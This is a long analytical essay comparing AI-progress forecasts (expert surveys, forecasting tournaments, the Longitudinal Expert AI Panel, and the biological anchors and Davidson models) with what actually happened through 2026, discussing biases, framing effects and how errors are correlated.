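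A change of wording that should have made almost no difference moved the median by about 70 years. Most respondents probably work out a date only when they see the question, so the exact years deserve little weight. Changes between rounds are more informative because the wording stays the same, and both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even these changes can be noisy. The occupation median was 26 years later in 2022 than in 2016, but only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

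### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski thinks that reporting the two medians separately lets readers choose the one they like. Of the 20 papers he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date for human-level AI, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. He therefore treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. The pooled answers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

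The pooled result also differs because Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose four out of five people are certain that something will happen by 2100, and the fifth is certain that it won't happen for a thousand years. The median probability for 2100 is 100%, while the mean is 80% and stays there for centuries. Answers about full automation are nearly this polarized, which is why the original averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843. The median removes such long tails, but it also ignores how large the minority is. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that his choice is an improvement.

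He also found faults in the curve fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly barely changed the overall result.

Pooling stops people from quoting only the earlier date, but if many respondents misread the occupation question, it also adds their error to the result. In that case, 2073 falls between the two dates without being a better estimate than either. The spread of opinion is probably more useful than any median. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

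### Grading the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) graded 32 of the narrower milestones from the 2016 survey, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form. A milestone is feasible if a lab could reach it within a year, so in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he could grade forecasts for the first five and a half years. Levermore estimated that the respondents had expected about nine milestones to be feasible by the end of that period, and judged that ten were. These judgments were partly subjective, and he gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

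*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* is online in two versions with slightly different scores. The version on AI Impacts' blog gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, and the one on AI Impacts' main website gives 0.21. The second figure is safer because that version lists all the forecasts and outcomes, and scoring them by Levermore's rule does give 0.21. In the main website's version, the score worsens to 0.27 (0.26 in the summary) if every date moves later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if every date moves earlier by the same factor. The blog version gives 0.26 and 0.27 for the same shifts, so the original dates scored best in both versions.

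This is decent evidence that the respondents were not badly biased in either direction over that period. It says less about whether they knew which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, which is the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. No one could have known that share in 2016, and Levermore's rule is a little harsh on the respondents, since it rounds most of their probabilities down. But the close match between nine and ten hides a lot of errors that canceled out. The respondents gave eight milestones at least a 50% chance by the grading date, and only half of them happened:

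| Milestone | Years until 50% chance | Feasible by the grading date? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Group unseen objects correctly | 4.5 | Yes |
| Win at StarCraft | 5 | No |
| Win at Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 5 | No |
| Sort very large lists | 5 | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |

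Levermore's rule scored each of the other six successes as having a 10% chance. They included transcribing speech as well as people do, writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions well. Levermore notes that AI had progressed faster than expected with text and code, and more slowly with games and robots.

He also gave each milestone the forecast for another one at random, which scored 0.31. That was a single draw, and it scored worse than the average over all possible reassignments, which is about 0.27. The respondents' 0.21 is better than that average, so they knew something about the order in which milestones would arrive, though less than the single draw suggests.

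### The mathematics milestone

The largest known error in the surveys is about mathematics. The 2023 questionnaire describes an AI that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. Respondents expected this in 2050, 27 years away and later than any of the other 38 milestones. In the next round, in December 2024, the median moved to about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The December 2024 median was therefore about 28 years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less far off in 2025, when its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such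 a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Forecasts for a related milestone go back further. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of finding and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by 2066. By 2023 the forecast had moved to 2045. AI could do this by 2026. The 2016 respondents had given it a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and one such event doesn't show that their forecasts were poor. But of the 24 milestones that Levermore scored at 10%, six had already happened by his grading date.

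The forecasts about AI research also look much too late. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a leading machine-learning paper in 2035, and to carry out a study and write a paper of that quality in 2042, both without further human input. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that leading companies are close to handing the execution of research entirely to AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor. These figures measure AI working alongside researchers, so they don't prove that AI can produce a whole paper from a one-sentence brief, but they make a wait until 2042 very hard to believe. The respondents also gave two simpler milestones, building a payment website and fine-tuning an open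 language model, at least an even chance by 2028. AI has almost certainly reached both early, since it already writes most of a leading lab's code.

AI looks slightly further ahead of the 2022 survey's forecasts than of the 2023 survey's, because the 2022 dates for the milestones in both surveys were a year later on average. The milestones most clearly behind forecast are the games and the laundry from the 2016 survey. They matter for HLMI because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 2040, and success in mathematics ahead of forecast is little evidence of whether that date is too late.

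### How the same people can be right and wrong

Knowing the field helps in forecasting near milestones. In 2016, a researcher could look at existing poker programs and judge how much they still lacked. No comparable program existed for famous open problems, so respondents had to guess how much harder these were than anything AI could do. The difficulty of a task for people was an obvious but poor guide. In 2025, Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many AI researchers probably made the same assumption.

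The errors are also correlated. Progress in language models brought forward writing, coding and question answering together, but did much less for robots. The 32 milestones are therefore closer to a few large tests than to 32 independent ones, and a forecaster can look accurate overall because one group came early and another came late. A set with more text milestones and fewer games would have made the same forecasters look too pessimistic about progress.

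Early scoring can also miss long-range errors completely. In Levermore's analysis, the 2016 forecast about theorems had one of the best scores. The respondents gave the milestone a low chance of happening by the grading date in 2023, and it had not happened, so the penalty was only 0.01. Their median date of 2066 was four decades too late, but a forecaster with a median of 2030 could have earned the same score.

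### Non-response

Since 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, the respondents might be unusual. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested the survey may have been biased toward alarm. That criticism concerns the answers about extinction more than the dates. AI Impacts replies that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

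The best evidence on whether non-response skewed the dates comes from groups whose response rates the team could measure. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Even if they made up half of the respondents, their share of those invited would be about 60%, and correcting for this would move the average date only about one year earlier. Researchers who did not respond for unmeasured reasons could differ by more, which might make all of the survey's dates somewhat too early or too late.

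Non-response can't explain the framing effects, because the team randomly assigned the question forms to people who were already taking the survey. It is also unlikely to explain the mathematics error. The researchers who didn't answer would have had to expect a solution decades sooner than respondents did, and no measured difference between groups is nearly that large.

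## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

To grade the 2016 survey, Levermore had to judge whether AI could already fold laundry or write good Python. Forecasting contests require less judgment from the grader because the organizers fix each question, its deadline and the source of the answer in advance. The questions that can be graded so far came due within a few years, so they cover intermediate events, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, rather than HLMI itself.

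### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group offered prizes for predicting the record scores on four AI benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The contestants, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored about 68%. They had considered both scores very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on classifying deliberately altered images.

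The forecasters had some bad luck, as the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could give. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, and AI reached it four years early.

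One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen after release. On the Lambada benchmark, for instance, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That example would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, though a single remembered case isn't a base rate.

Forecasts improved after the jump. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and a year later the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that Metaculus did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Two questions are too few to establish much skill, so he also checked the reasons he had published. He had listed most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that larger models would also be trained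 on more data.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split roughly equally between superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and submitted new forecasts. The contest offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

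By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
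| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. A forecaster with the superforecasters' probabilities could have given at most a 2.3% chance that all four outcomes would happen, since four events can't be more likely together than the least likely of them. With the experts' probabilities, the limit is 8.6%.

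The table favors the experts, but how strongly depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, an observer who initially trusted both groups equally could multiply the ratios between the two columns and get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts' probabilities were the better guide. But all four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning. If they were one event measured four times, the odds would be only about 3 to 1.

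The experts may also have heard sooner about Minerva, the model that set the 50.3% record on MATH at the end of June 2022, close to the deadline for the first round. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was only 55% in that round. They raised it later, after at least one participant had cited his contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

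The same people made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

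The experts were further from the truth on both of these questions. In both fields they had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them look better on AI and worse on climate. Their better results on AI could come from a deeper understanding of the technology. The climate results raise another possibility, that experts may generally expect a lot from new technologies, which helped on AI because progress there was unusually fast. A few questions in each field can't settle which explanation is right.

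Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay at its latest value and the other that its recent trend will continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, because some people's overestimates offset others' underestimates. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

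The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules because many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's forecasters did beat a no-change rule over 25 years, but more things change in 25 years than in two or three.

The no-change rule works very badly for AI benchmarks. The record on MATH was about 50% during the tournament and almost 70% by the following June. A forecaster who extrapolates instead has to choose which trend to continue, and can still be far off. For example, a straight line through the MATH records of August 2021 and June 2022 reaches 100% in mid-2023, some 30 points above the actual record.

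Todd describes the same difficulty in his own forecasts from early 2025. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he could not tell whether that would last. He often forecast halfway between the two trends, which was too low because the faster one continued. He also says he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Trend extrapolation compares well with human forecasts, but forecasters still have to judge which period and scale to use.

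### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

The publication AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Respondents expected very fast progress, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results with the survey's organizers.

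| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
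| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark medians were mostly close, and much more accurate than the Hypermind forecasts of 2021. The near-perfect median for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced, shortly after the survey opened, that its model o3 had scored about 24%. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% too low, and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests.

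Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for hacking and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised the rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise.

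The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But a correct starting figure would not have removed the error. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold. Here the forecasters did extrapolate a trend, but growth accelerated.

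Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, but she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. This contradicts the common belief that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average was not far from 80%, but this is weak evidence of calibration because everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes. One surprise, such as revenue, made many people wrong at once.

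### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

In the AI Digest survey, the respondents who were most accurate about 2025 did not agree about 2040. Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of respondents who expected it later. The short-timeline group scored −0.014 on average and the others scored +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

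The short-timeline group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But some people with long timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and think it matters less, so a contest to predict scores can't settle the disagreement over what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives this disagreement as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

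The 2022 tournament gave a similar result for beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill on short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones, or 38 questions on such varied subjects may measure skill too roughly to reveal a real relationship. Either way, the tournament can't yet show which participants' long-run views deserve more trust.

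The questions that resolve in 2030 may help a little in comparing superforecasters with experts. For one of them, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If it happens, the result will strongly favor the experts, who thought it nine times as likely. If it doesn't, the result will barely favor the superforecasters, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

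### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same panel every month. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US government tournament that was mostly about geopolitics. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Participants write down their reasons and usually give a range as well as a median.

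The panel follows the same people over time, while the researcher surveys invite whoever has recently published. Sarma and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to distinguish a real change of mind from noise, and may eventually show who responds best to new evidence.

The panel has so far been too cautious about AI capabilities. In its first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90% by then. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI nearly reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecast for software tasks before that survey closed.

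The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low almost immediately. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the results came out. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different ones. The jump from one problem to five therefore overstates how much more AI could do, though the 33% score still came nearly five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

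These examples also exaggerate how often the panel was too cautious, because a forecast of the highest score AI will reach by the end of 2026 can be proven too low before the year ends, but can't be proven too high until then. The FrontierMath result is stronger evidence because AI passed the forecast for 2030 by a wide margin with more than three years left.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. The median forecast for a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Across all the questions that allowed ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

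One of the panel's most quoted results, a 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, is better read as an expected share of the vote than as a probability. Murphy and colleagues reported it as the average expert's estimate of the chance of that scenario, the closest to what some company leaders predict. But the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for events. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, objected that the answers may not be probabilities. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most will choose something else, should answer 23% while giving "rapid" almost no chance of winning. The Institute agreed to correct a related problem in its wording.

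The experts' median of 2050 for AGI comes from Wave 8 of the panel, which ran in April and May 2026 and was published in June. Superforecasters said 2047. There was no earlier AGI date to compare these with. The Institute did repeat a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of other technologies, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10.

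Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's average hardly changed. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. A different mix of respondents can't explain these changes. They are small compared with the changes in individual answers, as 15% of participants went up and 11% went down by more than one level. The panel had seen AI progress exceed several of its forecasts in those nine months. Its members either gave this too little weight or doubted that benchmark scores help much in predicting how AI will affect society by 2040.

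Metaculus users' forecasts moved more, and in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 their median date for general AI was 2033, two years later than it had been a year earlier. The median then fell to November 2030. Some of this movement may come from changes in who was forecasting, since people constantly join and leave the platform.

### Forecasters compared in 2026

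Todd, who is also a member of the panel, compared several groups of forecasters in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

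Todd is probably right that underestimates were more common. The ranking is less well supported because it rests on informal comparisons, and company leaders choose what they predict while panelists answer whatever the Institute asks. Leaders were also allowed up to three times the stated period, which gave them much more room for error than the superforecasters had. In jessicata's collection, both graded claims by company heads about 2025 failed to come true on time.

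Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than experts. In Wave 8, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022, and perhaps they have since learned from their errors.

Todd's record is mixed. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, more than most of the panel, but AI passed that a year early. He also forecast that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks of up to six hours with 80% success. That still looked on track in October, when most of the panel's forecasts, of about three hours, had failed. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

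Cotra published more detailed forecasts for 2026 in January of that year. She named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she graded them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models:

| Area | Given 80% | In August | Given 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
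| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

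The dispute about the last task was over writing. AI had already proved new theorems, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to produce the paper alone. Cotra thinks AI beat the forecast in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

Cotra's overall impression is that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table only weakly supports that figure. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year. If these arrived at an even pace, about three would have come by mid-August, and she counted three or four. Her numerical forecasts were more clearly too low. In January she expected that by December AI could complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, up from tasks of just under five hours. By early March that forecast already looked too conservative.

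She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. On the other hand, people whose judgment she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and she does not think early success on the smaller milestones should automatically raise that estimate.

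### Short horizons, shared causes and benchmarks

Some of these contests included questions about 2030, 2040 or even 2100, but nearly all the forecasts that can be graded so far covered about three years or less. Over such periods a forecaster can do well by knowing which models are about to come out, but that knowledge is little help in forecasting 2040. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions. He argues that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of question. They need to learn the same about human forecasters, and the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few that provide evidence on this.

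The results also depend on too few separate causes, as the 2016 survey's milestones did. Language models improved faster than most people expected, so anyone generally optimistic about AI progress would have looked skilled at forecasting mathematics, programming and computer use. If progress had stalled, the same person would have been wrong about all three, as the experts in the 2022 tournament were about hydrogen and carbon capture. A ranking of forecasters from this period therefore partly reflects who was optimistic about one technology during a few years when it advanced quickly.

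Most of the questions are about benchmarks, which can be far from ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous bodies of code and many jobs running in parallel. A system can do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate AI research. Economic questions would be a better guide to transformative AI, but their results so far are mixed. Revenue has been far above forecast, but there has been little visible effect on growth or employment. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more.

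## Quantitative models and scenarios compared with what happened

Unlike survey respondents, people who build quantitative models have to write down the assumptions behind their forecast dates, so readers can compare some of those assumptions with events long before the dates arrive. Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy was the best known of the early 2020s, and several later models build on it.

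### The biological anchors model

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and how much the best-funded developer could buy in each later year, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecast date is when the second amount overtakes the first. Both are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

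Cotra based her estimate of the computation needed on the human brain. Her median estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she guessed that an artificial network with similar abilities would need ten times as much computation. Trends from earlier networks implied that a network this large would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single numbers, and her distribution for training computation centers on 10³⁰ FLOP.

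But the examples may have to last much longer than a second. A network that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while one that learns to run experiments may have to wait days for a result. If each example lasts about a day (10⁵ seconds), the total is 10³⁵ FLOP, or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3. Cotra didn't know which length was right, so she divided her probability among three ranges. She also gave some weight to three other biological comparisons:

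| Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has information | 10% |
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
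| None of these is enough | 10% |

Cotra estimated the other side of the comparison from three trends. The amount of computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest country's economic output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, also up to a limit.

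*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and considered any median from 2040 to 2080 plausible. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022.

### Which inputs held

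In February 2026 Alexander returned to the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report by John Crox that compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less predicted the wave of data-center construction. She had ignored the possibility that developers might also run each training job for longer, but her largest error was about algorithms.

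| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is simply 3.6 divided by 1.3, and it is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice. At a constant rate of growth, the time to cross twelve orders of magnitude is

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year).

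This gives 21.6 years at the assumed rate and 11.7 at the measured one, or about 2042 and 2032 counting from 2020. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13.0 years, so that input accounts for most of the gap.

Constant growth is a simplification that Cotra did not make. Her spending estimates rise steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterward, when her central rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. This slower growth is one reason her median was 2052 and not 2042. The measured rate may not last either, because developers can't multiply their spending indefinitely. In late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on computation was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these figures cover all the companies' computing, not just their largest training jobs.

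The audit tests only the inputs. Nobody has trained a model that is transformative by Cotra's definition, so nobody knows whether 10³⁵ FLOP is close to what is required. Alexander is comparing her date with today's forecasts when he says it was about twenty years too late. It would be surprising if 2050 turned out to be right, but events haven't yet ruled it out.

### The estimate of algorithmic progress

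Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. She based her estimate mainly on two records. The first came from the researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had, so the computation required halved roughly every 16 months. The second record was for commercial optimization software, which solves problems such as scheduling. On fixed hardware, the time it took to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

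Cotra then assumed slower progress than either record showed, because researchers could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a classifier, but not a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

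Efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year for the classifiers and 1.9-fold a year for the optimization software. Cotra assumed 1.3-fold, and Epoch AI's figure for recent AI is 3.0-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her downward adjustment explains 30% to 45% of the error, depending on which record is the starting point. The rest comes from the records themselves, since even the faster one showed much slower growth than what happened. A third source she considered, Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, wouldn't have helped, because the colleague's summary she relied on put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

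Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. There was much more left to improve at the frontier of AI. That seems plausible, but it was hard to know in 2020, when few other measurements existed.

### Davidson's revision and its rerun

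Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out, in which AI helps with AI research and so makes the next improvement come sooner. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. Without help from AI, that would take 7.2 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and 3.9 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. According to Alexander, adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

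Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but that result also depended on Crox's own estimate of what AI could already do. Crox started from a version of the model in which AI could automate the whole economy in about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 5,000 times less computation than Davidson had assumed. That change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the average across his faster and slower scenarios was 2030. Only about half of the shift therefore came from measurements, and the rest depended on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data.

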